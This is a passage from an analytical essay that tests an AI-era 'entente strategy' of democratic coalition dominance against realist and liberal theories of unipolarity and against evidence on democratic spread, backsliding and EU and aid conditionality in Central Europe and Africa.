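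Both realists thought the strategy would fail. Layne argued that generous leadership erodes the leader's advantage, because allies that spend little on defence can invest more in their economies, and open trade spreads the leader's technology abroad. A leader could instead attack a rising challenger, but growth would eventually produce another, and no country can fight preventive wars indefinitely. He also warned that a protector will be tempted to demand something from its allies in return. In February 1992 Vice-President Dan Quayle had linked the American commitment to NATO with European concessions in trade talks. Waltz called the wish to keep the world unipolar "doomed", and the effort to do so "the surest way to undermine it".

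Germany and Japan nevertheless stayed in the American alliance system, and neither became an independent military power. Waltz himself accepted that the United States had suppressed balancing in Europe. He quoted a European diplomat who said that Europeans could agree on American leadership "but not on one of our own", since a dominant neighbour would worry them more than a distant ally. The drafters' method may therefore have worked on the allies that worried them, but the main challenger turned out to be China, which was outside the alliances and did not depend on American protection.

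### Wohlforth's case for a lasting lead

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity was peaceful and durable, contrary to the usual view that it was unstable and prone to conflict. He thought the main threat to it was that the United States would fail to stay involved abroad.

In a passage that Layne quotes, Wohlforth writes that above a certain "threshold concentration of power in the strongest state" a counterbalance becomes "prohibitively costly". A state slightly weaker than the leader can hope to catch up by arming or by finding an ally, but one that is far behind in every kind of power would have to spend heavily for decades and would anger the leader long before the spending produced results. Wohlforth believed that the United States was well past the threshold, and that the other powers could see this and so had no reason to begin a contest they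 would lose.

Geography made the American position even safer. France under Louis XIV and Germany under Hitler shared a continent with the countries they threatened, so their neighbours had to resist them. Two oceans separate the United States from the other great powers. A state in Europe or Asia that armed itself to match the Americans would frighten its neighbours first, and they would probably turn to the United States for help. Wohlforth also doubted that several weaker states could match American power by joining together, because an alliance is much less efficient than a single state at producing and using power.

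According to Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011), Wohlforth expected that no country would be able to challenge the United States for many decades. For the first ten or fifteen years, his predictions held up much better than those of his opponents. Brooks and Wohlforth pointed to Russia's accelerating decline and Japan's stagnation in *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002), and Krauthammer agreed in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* that American dominance had grown "contrary to expectation".

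Whether American primacy has lasted is now disputed. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2023) denies that it is over. A critic at the Cato Institute replies that a state can count as a great power while being far weaker than the strongest one, as Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan did. Part of this dispute is over the definition of a great power, but Wohlforth's threshold also depends on what a rival is trying to do. Matching the United States worldwide may still be too expensive for any state, but making it dangerous for American forces to operate near one's own coast costs far less. Brookings' *The Rise and Fall of the Unipolar Concert* describes China as building up weapons for that purpose, a more limited kind of balancing that the high cost of equality with the United States did not deter.

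### Ikenberry and the leader that ties its own hands

Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) compares the settlements that followed the great wars of modern history, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. He observed that a victorious state is unusually powerful but cannot count on staying so. It can dominate the losers and its weaker allies, withdraw, or offer a bargain in which it accepts rules and institutions that limit what it may do and the weaker states accept its leadership. The weaker states get a say in decisions and some protection against abuse. The leader spends less on coercion and secures arrangements that may still serve it after its power declines.

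Ikenberry thought that democracies could make more credible promises of restraint, because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their officials, and because treaties are hard to abandon quietly. He used this to explain why Western Europe and Japan had not balanced against the United States after 1945 or after 1991. He predicted that American leadership would last as long as the United States continued to accept limits, and he set no date for its end.

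Waltz answered that strong states create institutions and keep them only while it suits them. He cited the 1944 Bretton Woods monetary system, which tied other currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold. President Nixon abandoned it in 1971, without consulting his allies, when it no longer served American interests. Waltz also thought NATO survived the Cold War mainly because the United States wanted it to. Nixon's decision shows that institutions bind a powerful state only loosely. But the allies stayed despite their complaints, which suggests that an imperfect promise of restraint can be enough for countries that also need protection.

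Ikenberry (2002) later edited *America Unrivaled*, a book on the durability and management of unipolarity with chapters by Waltz and Wohlforth. That year he also warned in *Foreign Affairs* that the Bush administration's readiness to act alone and strike first would provoke resistance, a prediction that the invasion of Iraq soon tested.

### Resistance without arms

In November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously demanded that Iraq disarm. The United States, Britain and Spain then drafted a further resolution that would have opened the way to war. France, Germany and Russia opposed it, and France said it would use its veto. The sponsors did not have enough votes, so they withdrew the draft without a vote on 17 March 2003. The invasion began three days later.

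Nobody had armed against the United States or formed an alliance to fight it. Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued in *International Security* in 2005 that states were nonetheless balancing against it by other means. They called this *soft balancing*, which Layne defines as the use of diplomacy, international institutions and international law to constrain a dominant state and deny its actions legitimacy. States that practise it do not expect the dominant state to conquer them, but they want to make it harder for that state to act alone. Pape's evidence included the Turkish parliament's refusal to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. He thought soft balancing could establish a basis for military balancing later.

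Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth replied in the same issue that each government had its own reasons for opposing the war. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, was fighting a close election in 2002, and most of his voters were against a war. Turkey feared that the fall of Saddam Hussein would lead to a Kurdish state on its border. These governments might well have opposed the war even if the United States had been much weaker. To show that soft balancing had occurred, Pape and Paul needed evidence that governments were trying to limit American power in general, because otherwise the term would cover any disagreement with Washington.

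The later history mostly supports Brooks and Wohlforth. A writer for The Globalist predicted during the crisis that it would mark "the rebirth of balance of power politics", with France, Germany, Russia and China in a lasting coalition. But Germany and France soon elected leaders closer to Washington, and in 2009 France rejoined NATO's military command, which it had left in 1966. Opposition in 2003 did not save Saddam Hussein, but it made the war more expensive for the United States. Allies had paid most of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, but very few offered to share the cost of this one.

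States that do not balance against a leader may still decline to help it. Brooks and Wohlforth proposed that the United States use its strength to rebuild the world's institutions. A contributor to *World Out of Balance* (2011), a symposium on their book, argued that if unipolar politics works as they describe, other states have little incentive to cooperate. The entente strategy has the same problem, because it needs countries to support its political programme and rivals to give up competing, and the absence of an opposing alliance would not bring about either.

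### What the theories imply for a permanent lead

The entente strategy has one advantage over the American position of the 1990s: a coalition of democracies would presumably include Germany and Japan, the two potential rivals at issue in Layne's work and the 1992 guidance. China would remain outside and would have more to fear from a united group of rich countries than from the United States alone.

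For Waltz and Layne, the third condition (that rivals accept the bargain) is the hardest to meet. A Chinese government would judge the coalition by its capabilities rather than its promise of shared benefits, which a later American president might withdraw. Announcing that the lead was meant to be permanent would worsen the security dilemma. The theory also casts doubt on the sixth condition (that the lead lasts). Layne thought that generous leading states help others catch up, and the coalition's incentive for cooperation is medicine and economic growth for as many countries as possible.

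Nuclear weapons make the first condition (that a lead in AI yields superiority) harder to meet. In 2000 Waltz counted between five and seven Chinese missiles that could reach almost any American target, and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. He doubted that the United States would risk Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego on the chance that it had missed a few of them. He thought this arsenal, though tiny beside the American one, was enough to deter an attack. So the coalition could lead in every other kind of weapon and still be unable to force China to accept its terms, unless AI gave it a reliable way to find and stop nearly all of China's warheads.

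Wohlforth is more hopeful for the coalition on the first and third conditions. If its superiority were large enough, rivals would see that competition was futile and might settle for the benefits. But the American lead of 1999 covered wealth, technology and armed force, and other countries would have needed decades to close it. Amodei himself estimates that the lead in AI is a matter of months, so a rival has no reason to give up. Wohlforth's doubts about alliances also count against the plan, because this time the leader would be a group of states that would have to agree on chip exports, military policy and the terms of the bargain.

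Ikenberry's argument concerns the third and sixth conditions, and it would change the plan the most. He would expect rivals to resist less if the coalition gave them a say in the rules and accepted limits they could check. Amodei's September 2026 proposal for verified agreements with authoritarian governments goes some way in that direction, but it is difficult to combine with military superiority, because limits strict enough to reassure China would also weaken the coalition's means of pressing it. Ikenberry's best evidence comes from allies that already wanted American protection against the Soviet Union, so it is a poor guide to how an adversary would respond. He expected the leader's power to fade but thought the rules might survive if others found them useful. A coalition that followed his advice would use a temporary lead to establish rules it could accept after losing that lead, and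 it would not need to announce that the lead was permanent.

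## The worldwide spread of democracy after 1989 and its reversal

From 1960 to 1990, between 30 and 40 per cent of the world's sovereign states were democracies. *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix, 2011) puts the share at almost two-thirds by the end of the century. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom around the world, counted 69 electoral democracies in 1989 and 120 in 2000.

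The spread of democracy after 1989 is the best evidence for the fourth condition of the entente strategy, that democracy advances within countries once democracies are stronger than their rivals. But the gains stopped while the United States was still far stronger than any rival, and by some measures most of them have since been lost.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, publishes the most detailed figures. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 democracies in 1975, a peak of 95 in 2016, and 87 in 2025, alongside 92 autocracies. The number of liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures can also restrain the government, peaked at 45 in 2009 and has since fallen to 31. Freedom House's count of electoral democracies has fallen to 106 of 195 countries (Democracy Without Borders, 2026), though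 Freedom House has also made its definition stricter since 2000.

The fall looks much worse when measured by population. By V-Dem's figures, half of the world's population lived in democracies in 2005, and 26 per cent did in 2025. According to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), the share living in countries it rates Free fell from 46 to 21 per cent over two decades. Our World in Data, which uses V-Dem's classification, estimates that the number of people in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025.

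India alone accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall in each percentage, because it has about 17 per cent of the world's people and V-Dem now classes it as an autocracy and Freedom House as only Partly Free. Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population because democracy is rule by the people, and that is the right way to measure how many people have lost political rights. But testing whether a dominant power spreads democracy requires counting each government as one case, however many people it rules.

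### How the indices work and when the decline began

V-Dem asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate the countries they know on such things as how far the government censors the media, and a statistical model combines their ratings. The main result is the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. One part covers elections, the right to vote, and freedom of speech and association. The other covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and the power of courts and parliaments to check the executive. V-Dem uses the same data to sort countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies (which hold elections that are not free or fair enough), electoral democracies and liberal democracies.

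In 2025, 13 of the democracies and 8 of the autocracies were so close to the dividing line that they might belong on the other side. The true number of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95, and the peak figure was also uncertain. A drop of eight countries since 2016 is weak evidence of decline by itself, and the underlying scores are a better guide.

Freedom House's analysts score each country from 0 to 4 on each of 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties, for a total of up to 100, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre explains in *The Report “Freedom in the World 2026. The Growing Shadow of Autocracy”* (2026). Freedom House uses these scores to classify countries as Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

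Freedom House dates the decline from 2006, ten years before V-Dem's count of democracies peaked. The dates differ mainly because Freedom House compares the number of countries whose scores fell in a given year with the number whose scores rose. Falls have outnumbered rises for 20 years running, most recently by 54 to 35. A country that starts well above the threshold can lose points for a decade before it stops being a democracy, so a count of democracies starts to fall later. Freedom House's own categories also change more slowly than its scores. Richter (2026), in *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground*, notes that the share of countries rated Free has stayed at about 45 per cent since 2005.

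The date also depends on how one averages the scores. The table gives V-Dem's results for the Liberal Democracy Index.

| Weight given to each country | Peak | Fall from the peak by 2025 | When the average was last this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | More than 36% | Not in the past 50 years |

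China's economy has grown faster than those of the rich democracies, which pulls down the average in the last row even in a year when no country's politics change. The fall in that average shows that democracies have a shrinking share of the world's wealth, which matters for the balance of power, but it does not show that governments were already becoming less democratic in 2000.

### The dispute over the decline

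Both organisations rely on expert judgement, so perhaps the experts have become more pessimistic while governments have changed little. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked at verifiable facts, such as how well governments do in elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. (*Democratic backsliding* is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by elected governments.) To explain the difference from the expert ratings, Little and Meng considered whether experts were biased or leaders had turned to subtler methods that election results do not reveal.

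V-Dem scholars replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the answer depends heavily on what one means by democracy, and that easily counted facts cover only part of it. Gorokhovskaia, replying for Freedom House in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), disputed the suggestion that a media echo chamber of alarm about democracy had influenced the organization's coders.

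Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026) lists media freedom, personal expression and due process as the freedoms that have suffered most, and all three are hard to measure objectively. Nord and colleagues find that freedom of expression worsened substantially in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025 and improved in 11, while the quality of elections worsened in 22 and improved in 7. Little and Meng's indicators would miss much of this damage, because a government can bully newspaper owners and pack the courts and still occasionally lose an election. But these are also the matters on which experts have to use the most judgement, so the pattern fits either explanation. A guide by Democratic Erosion (2025) likewise notes that subjective measures are more open to bias, while objective ones may overlook important kinds of erosion.

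Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tried to avoid this problem by predicting the expert scores from observable facts alone. They found that the decline began later and was milder than some of the original indices show. Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, accept that backsliding is happening in at least some countries. It seems safe to say that democracy stopped advancing in the average country and then slipped somewhat, with much larger losses in a few very populous ones. The fourth condition requires democracy to advance, so even the most optimistic reading is a problem for it, because democracy stood still on Little and Meng's figures.

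In "The Myth of Democratic Recession" (2015), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argued that observers had counted too many democracies in the 1990s. When the Cold War ended, many dictators lost their foreign backers and ran out of money. They allowed opposition parties and newspapers because they were too weak to suppress them, and outsiders mistook this for a transition to democracy. When these rulers regained their strength and tightened control again, outsiders recorded a democratic failure, although the countries had never been democracies. Levitsky and Way had earlier named this kind of regime *competitive authoritarianism*. It holds real elections, but the competition heavily favours those in power.

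If they are right, the spread of democracy and its reversal are both smaller than they look, and American primacy deserves less credit for the spread. Their argument cannot explain everything since. They wrote before V-Dem's count peaked, and India had been a democracy for decades before its scores fell.

### Sudden shifts in power and waves of regime change

Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, has tested whether the balance of power between the leading states affects how other countries are governed. In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), he argues that democracy, fascism and communism all spread in bursts during the twentieth century, following *hegemonic shocks*, or abrupt changes in the relative power of the leading states. His book *Aftershocks* (2017) examines four such shocks: the First World War, the Great Depression, the Second World War and the Soviet collapse.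 He describes three ways in which the winner's form of government spreads:

- Coercion: a shock makes it cheaper, and more acceptable to others, for the winner to impose its own system on weaker states, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945.
- Inducement: the winner can quickly extend its trade, aid and patronage, which changes what other governments and their opponents stand to gain from reform.
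- Emulation: victory seems to prove that the winner's system works, and people elsewhere copy it without being asked.

Gunitsky tests statistically whether countries were more democratic after the United States had gained a larger share of the power held by the leading states. His data cover 1900 to 2000 and include more than 7,000 country-years (each is one country in one year). He measures democracy with the Polity index, which scores governments from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. He measures power with an index that combines population, steel output, energy use, the size and cost of armed forces, and other measures. He controls for each country's income and political history, and for how democratic its neighbours and the rest of the world were.

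Democracy tended to increase when the American share of power rose. *Robustness Checks*, the supplement to the article, reports a coefficient of 2.6 for a one-year change in that share (standard error 0.7) and 16.9 for the average yearly change over five years (standard error 3.5). In a version that compares each country only with itself over time, the five-year coefficient is 11.7 for the United States, −23.7 for the Soviet Union and −31.1 for Nazi Germany. Democracy therefore tended to retreat when either dictatorship gained power, as the theory predicts. The results are weaker when the test classes countries simply as democracies or dictatorships, and in one version the American effect is no longer statistically significant.

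These coefficients look large, but the effect they imply is small. If the share runs from 0 to 1, as their size suggests, an American gain of one percentage point a year for five years would raise the average country's score by about 0.17 on a 21-point scale. A gain of five percentage points a year would still raise it by less than one point. A few countries can change dramatically even when the average effect is small, but shifts in American power explain only a modest part of how democratic the typical country was.

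Gunitsky also explains why democratic waves recede. For a short time, the pressure to democratise is strong enough to overcome obstacles such as poverty, ethnic conflict or the lack of a democratic tradition. He calls this *democratic overstretch* and compares it to a stock-market bubble. When the pressure passes, the obstacles return and some of the new democracies fail. Nearly the whole wave after the First World War collapsed, while the wave after the Soviet collapse failed partially but persistently in Africa. He concludes that countries that democratise during a wave are systematically more fragile than those that democratise for domestic reasons.

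This is a serious warning for the fourth condition. The coalition would spread democracy most successfully just after gaining its lead, and many of the new democracies would be in countries that could not sustain them.

### Income and the great powers

Amodei expects growing prosperity to favour democracy. Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, tested a similar idea with data on all sovereign states from 1820 to 2000. He also asked whether the effect of income depends on which great powers dominate the world.

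His theory starts from the conflict between rich and poor over taxes. In a poor and unequal country, the rich expect a democratic majority to take much of their wealth, so they prefer to pay for repression. As a country develops, inequality usually falls, the rich lose less from each tax, and they hold more of their wealth in forms they can move abroad if taxes rise too far. Democracy then costs them less than maintaining a dictatorship.

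To test this, Boix relates each country's Polity score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, to its earlier income and score. He controls for fixed differences between countries and for events that affected all countries in a given year. He estimates that doubling income raises the score by about 0.2 in the long run. The effect fades as countries get richer, and above about $10,000 per person (in 1996 dollars), further growth makes democracies more stable but does not make a dictatorship more likely to fall.

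Acemoglu and colleagues disagree, because they found no causal effect of income on democracy from 1960 to 2000. Boix replies that the Cold War weakened the effect for much of that period, and that it appears clearly in a longer record. He also tests whether democracy causes the wealth instead, using several indirect measures of income, such as the growth of a country's trading partners. He finds that it doesn't, although one of these tests is statistically weak.

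He then sorts the years into four international orders according to who the great powers were and how they formed alliances. An estimate of the effect of income follows for each:

| International order | Years | Effect of income on democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian powers dominate | 1800–1848 | −0.03 |
| Alliances cut across forms of government | 1849–1917 | 0.08 |
| Democracies and dictatorships in rival camps | 1933–1990 | 0.10 |
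| Democratic powers dominate | 1918–1932, 1991–2000 | 0.17 |

Boix explains the difference by what a democratic great power has to fear. During the Cold War, the United States often backed dictators in poor countries because a revolutionary government might join the Soviet side. With no such rival, it could afford to let its clients hold elections. He estimates that a rise in income from $1,000 to $12,000 adds 0.5 to a country's democracy score under a democratic order, but only 0.15 under rival camps or mixed alliances. (The estimates in the table suggest a gap closer to two to one.)

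This supports the entente strategy better than anything in Gunitsky's work, because it implies that prosperity and democratic dominance reinforce each other. But the benefit is mostly in starting democracies. Income's effect on transitions to democracy is more than twice as large under a democratic order as under rival camps (0.096 against 0.043), while its effect in preventing democracies from breaking down is almost the same (0.060 against 0.055). Boix's results therefore give little reason to think that income does more to sustain new democracies when a democratic power is dominant.

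His evidence for the democratic order also comes from only two short periods. In the first, which ended in 1932, the United States largely stayed out of Europe's politics, and several of the new European democracies fell to dictators. The second is the 1990s, and the data stop in 2000, before most of the decline, so they cannot show whether a democratic order keeps working after its first decade.

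In Boix's theory, prosperity leads to democracy through changes inside a society, such as less inequality and more mobile wealth. Oil exports can make a country rich without those changes, and he finds that dependence on them blocks transitions to democracy. If the coalition supplied cures and cheap goods to a dictatorship that controlled their distribution, the result might resemble oil wealth more than the development that led to democracy in his data.

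### The problem of timing

A wave of democratisation began with Portugal's revolution in 1974 and peaked after the Cold War. It had reached much of Latin America, the Philippines and South Korea before the United States became the only superpower.

American policy may still have helped. Boix points to South Korea, an American ally throughout. In the crisis of 1979–80, Washington feared another revolution like Iran's and preferred the authoritarian status quo, but in 1987 it strongly supported the transition to democracy. By then South Korea was richer and Washington was less afraid of what an election might bring, though the United States was not yet the sole superpower. This suggests that how a great power uses its influence matters at least as much as how far ahead it is.

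In Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (2019), Kyle Lascurettes, a professor at Lewis & Clark College, raised a different difficulty, concerning the timing of the 1989 revolutions in Central Europe. On the index of power that Gunitsky uses, the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in the mid-1980s. Its score fell only slightly between 1985 and 1988, and most of the drop came between 1990 and 1992, after the communist governments of Central Europe had fallen. Lascurettes suggested that their fall partly caused the loss of Soviet power, whereas the theory requires the loss of power to come first. The index is also a poor guide to which country was stronger, since it counts steel and soldiers but not the quality of technology.

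Gunitsky replied that Soviet domestic reforms may well have caused the shock, but that the decline of a great power led to a wave of change elsewhere, as earlier declines had done. This accounts for the Soviet Union's own reforms but does not fully answer the point about Central Europe, where the governments fell before most of the decline. By 1989, Gorbachev would no longer send troops to save them. Boix's figures show how much this mattered. He estimated that Soviet control lowered a country's democracy score by almost 0.2, about as much as doubling its income would raise it.

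If democracy spread in Central Europe because a foreign dictatorship stopped suppressing it, the entente strategy could repeat that result only where a foreign autocracy is suppressing democracy now. Few of today's dictatorships depend on foreign troops as East Germany's did. China's certainly does not, so weakening its international position would not deprive the government of troops it needs to stay in power.

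The end of the wave fits the theory of dominance even less well. V-Dem's population-weighted average peaked in 2003, and Freedom House's long run of declines began in 2006. At the time, the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending. Boix might answer that the order stopped being democratic when China became a great power, but few people would have called China the equal of the United States that early. The 2008 financial crisis damaged the reputation of the American model, but it also came after the decline had started.

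Defenders of the link between power and democracy could say that the United States misused its position. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 discredited democracy promotion, and the campaign against terrorism gave Washington new reasons to work with dictators. This is probably partly true, but it makes the fourth condition depend on the fifth, which requires the leading states to use their power wisely. Gunitsky offers another explanation in his reply to the roundtable. After 1991 the United States faced fewer constraints but also fewer threats, so it had less reason to make a sustained effort to influence how other countries were governed. A coalition that had won the contest over AI might lose interest in the same way.

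Other waves have had little to do with a dominant power. In *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (2018), Gunitsky identifies thirteen democratic waves and attributes some to links between neighbouring countries rather than to changes among the great powers. For example, protesters in one country can learn from those in another regardless of which great power is strongest.

Gunitsky's statistics also measure changes in a country's share of power, not its size. He argues that democracy spreads because one side has just won and the other has just lost, and that the effect fades with time. An eternal 1991 would preserve the American position of that year, but it could not keep repeating the Soviet collapse. If democracy kept spreading after the first few years, the causes would have to be within each country.

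## How rewards for democratic reform worked in Central Europe and in sub-Saharan Africa

After the Cold War, Western governments offered rewards for political reform in both Central Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. Central European countries could earn membership of the European Union (EU), while African governments could earn aid. Political scientists use the term *conditionality* for making aid, trade or membership depend on political reform. Both regions dealt with the same group of rich democracies, and the Soviet collapse had left both without another patron of comparable weight. Comparing them is the closest the 1990s come to a test of the entente strategy's second condition, that the coalition's rewards win over third countries.

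### EU membership as an incentive

In June 1993, EU leaders meeting in Copenhagen promised that the countries of Central and Eastern Europe could join once they met three criteria:

- stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities
- a market economy that can withstand competition inside the EU
- the ability to take on the obligations of membership, including the whole body of EU law

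The European Commission, the EU's executive, assessed each applicant's progress, and the member governments then decided unanimously whether to open negotiations. They divided EU law into 31 chapters, such as agriculture, competition and the environment, and closed each one when the applicant had satisfied them. The applicant had to adopt all of it and could negotiate mainly over how long it had to do so. From 1998 the Commission also published a yearly report on every applicant, so that governments, opposition parties and investors could see what was still missing.

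Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, treat this as a bargain in which a government weighs the reward against what it would lose by meeting the conditions. On this reasoning, the government complies if (p − q) × R > C, where R is the value of the reward to the government, C is what it would lose by complying, p is the chance of getting the reward after complying, and q is the chance of getting it without complying. Even a very large reward has no effect if the EU would give it regardless or would never give it.

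The less the EU needs a country, the more believable its threat to keep that country out, but the less believable its promise to let it in. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier add that as negotiations advance, the EU invests so much in the candidate that its promise becomes more believable and its threat less so. They also expect conditions to work better when they are clear, when the reward is near, and when no other power offers something comparable with less demanding conditions. The greatest loss a ruler risks by complying is usually the loss of office, so one who stays in power by controlling the courts and the media may find no reward large enough to give up that control.

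### Slovakia under Mečiar

Slovakia became independent when Czechoslovakia split in 1993. Vladimír Mečiar, who led its government for most of the next five years, won real elections but abused his power in office. Parliament stripped a deputy of his seat after he left Mečiar's party, and did not restore it when the Constitutional Court ruled in his favour. In 1995 kidnappers took the son of Mečiar's main opponent, President Michal Kováč, to Austria, and the evidence pointed to the Slovak secret service.

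The EU protested several times, to little effect. In July 1997 the Commission reported that Slovakia was the only one of the ten Central and East European applicants to fail the political criterion. That December, EU leaders agreed to open negotiations with five of the others, including Slovakia's neighbours Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, and left Slovakia out.

Mečiar did not reform. His party came first in the election of September 1998, with 27 per cent of the vote, but could not find enough partners to govern. Four opposition parties, including the party of the Hungarian minority, held 93 of the 150 seats and formed a government under Mikuláš Dzurinda. Slovakia began membership negotiations with the EU in early 2000, closed them at the end of 2002 together with countries that had started two years earlier, and joined with them in May 2004.

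In *Europe Undivided* (2005), the political scientist Milada Anna Vachudova distinguished the EU's passive leverage, the mere attraction of membership, from its active leverage, the deliberate use of conditions. Passive leverage did little to restrain rulers like Mečiar in the early 1990s. Active leverage helped their opponents, though it did not convert the rulers themselves. It gave quarrelling opposition parties a programme they could share and gave voters an outside judgement of what they were losing because of their government.

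Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) reached a compatible result in *Governance by Conditionality*. Using case studies across many countries and policy areas, they found that external incentives best explained the adoption of EU rules. Their later paper adds that adoption was limited and selective until the EU offered membership. These findings are strong on regulation, where governments had little to lose, but weaker on democracy, because Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had democratised before the EU made any firm offer. Slovakia is more informative because its government resisted. The EU shares the credit there with Slovak civic groups, which ran a large campaign to get people to vote, and turnout reached 84 per cent. Conditionality also required an election that the ruler could lose.

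### Where the promise lost credibility

The EU formally offered Turkey and the countries of the Western Balkans the same reward, with less success. According to Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's 2017 paper, the EU accounted for almost 75 per cent of the Western Balkans' trade, China for 5.5 per cent and Russia for 4.7 per cent. The threat of exclusion was therefore as credible as ever, but candidates had come to doubt that the EU would admit them if they met its conditions.

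Turkey had the most reason to doubt that reform would lead to EU membership. Between 2005 and 2010, 55 to 59 per cent of people in EU countries opposed Turkish membership, whether or not Turkey met the conditions. Austria and France said they would hold referendums on Turkish entry, and vetoes, mostly from Cyprus and France, froze about half the negotiating chapters. Turkey had reformed while membership seemed possible, but it became less democratic after that prospect faded.

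Macedonia followed a similar path after Greece blocked the start of its negotiations in 2009 over the country's name. It became North Macedonia in 2019 to satisfy Greece, but France and later Bulgaria then held up the talks for other reasons. These countries were also poorer than the earlier applicants, with weaker states and recent ethnic conflicts, so reform was harder for them too. The paper cannot fully separate this difficulty from the loss of credibility, but Turkey's reversal as its prospects faded suggests that credibility mattered.

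### Hungary and the limits of leverage after entry

The EU can grant the reward of membership only once. After a country joins, the EU has to rely on penalties much smaller than exclusion. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier therefore expected new members to slip back, but from 2008 to 2015 most of them had better records of complying with ordinary EU law than older members did, with Poland the main exception. The Commission can take a government that breaks these rules to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine it.

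Democracy has weaker protection. Article 7 of the EU treaty lets member states suspend some of a country's rights, including its vote, for serious and persistent breaches of EU values. All the other governments must first agree that such a breach exists, so a single ally can block the suspension.

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in the Hungarian parliament in 2010, enough to replace the constitution on its own. It then rewrote the electoral rules and brought the courts and much of the media under its influence. One of its first measures forced many judges to retire early. The European Commission challenged this under EU employment law and won, but Hungary compensated judges instead of reinstating them, so it complied with the judgment and kept the political gain. Romania's government, by contrast, mostly gave way when the EU objected to its unlawful attempt to remove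 an unpopular president. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier attribute the difference to how much each government's hold on power depended on what the EU wanted it to stop. Romania's president was unlikely to win re-election anyway, whereas Orbán's changes protected his own position.

The European Parliament began the Article 7 procedure against Hungary in 2018, but member governments never voted to impose sanctions. Withholding money proved more useful. A 2020 law lets governments suspend EU funds by a weighted majority, without unanimity, if a country's breaches of the rule of law put the EU budget at risk. In December 2022 they suspended €6.3 billion meant for Hungary, and the Commission held back other funds under separate rules.

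Hungary had bargaining power of its own because it was an EU member. In December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion, citing Hungary's judicial reforms, on the eve of a summit at which Orbán was threatening to veto membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament challenged the decision in court. Most of the remaining funds stayed frozen, and in 2024 Hungary borrowed €1 billion from Chinese banks, a small sum compared with the EU funds but one that came without conditions on judicial reform.

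In April 2026 Hungarian voters ended Orbán's sixteen years in office. Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which had promised to get the frozen EU money released, won more than two-thirds of the seats. As in Slovakia in 1998, the EU's penalty gave the opposition an issue to campaign on, and voters changed the government. But the change took four times as long, Article 7 played almost no direct part, and the frozen funds were one grievance among several, along with high inflation, a stagnant economy and corruption.

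The new government could change the laws that Orbán had protected with a two-thirds requirement, but it had only until the end of August 2026 to meet the conditions attached to EU recovery money. In Poland, where an opposition coalition had won the 2023 election, the Commission unblocked up to €137 billion within months, before the government had undone most of its predecessor's changes to the courts. The EU was again quick to reward a change of government, though it had been much less able to force a sitting government to change course.

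### Conditional aid in Africa

In 1990 the United States, Britain and France announced that they would link future economic aid to democracy and human rights. Levitsky and Way (2010), in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, report that the number of sub-Saharan African states with a single legal party fell from 29 in 1989 to zero in 1994.

Kenya was one of them. Western governments had long supported President Daniel arap Moi as a reliable anti-communist. In November 1991, donors meeting in Paris suspended new aid for six months and asked for political as well as economic reform. Within weeks, Kenya's parliament repealed the clause that had made Moi's party the only legal one. Moi won the multiparty presidential election of December 1992 with about 36 per cent of the vote, because the opposition split the rest among three main candidates. His side controlled the broadcasters and the state's resources,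 and ethnic violence had driven many people from their homes in areas that supported the opposition. Donors began to restore aid the following year.

Moi gave up the one-party state but kept the presidency until 2002. He said that politics "is not like football, deserving a level playing field", a line that Levitsky and Way use to introduce their definition of competitive authoritarianism. Western pressure focused on multiparty elections, which foreigners could observe, and often ignored press freedom and the use of state money in campaigns. The donors had asked for something Moi could survive, so C in the inequality was fairly low. C was much higher for Mečiar, because EU membership required him to stop the practices that kept him strong.

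#### Aid before and after the Cold War

In *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004), Thad Dunning tested whether threats like the one against Kenya worked in general. An earlier study had found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy in sub-Saharan African countries from 1975 to 1997. Dunning reanalysed its data and found the effect only in the years after the Cold War.

He attributes this to credibility. A dictator could expect aid to continue whatever he did, as long as donors feared losing him to the Soviet side. In the inequality, q was almost as high as p until the Soviet Union collapsed.

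*Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) finds a similar break in data for 1973 to 2010. On average, aid made democratic change less likely only during the Cold War, but dictatorships of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change after it ended. This supports Dunning's explanation, because those are the governments donors would least like to lose.

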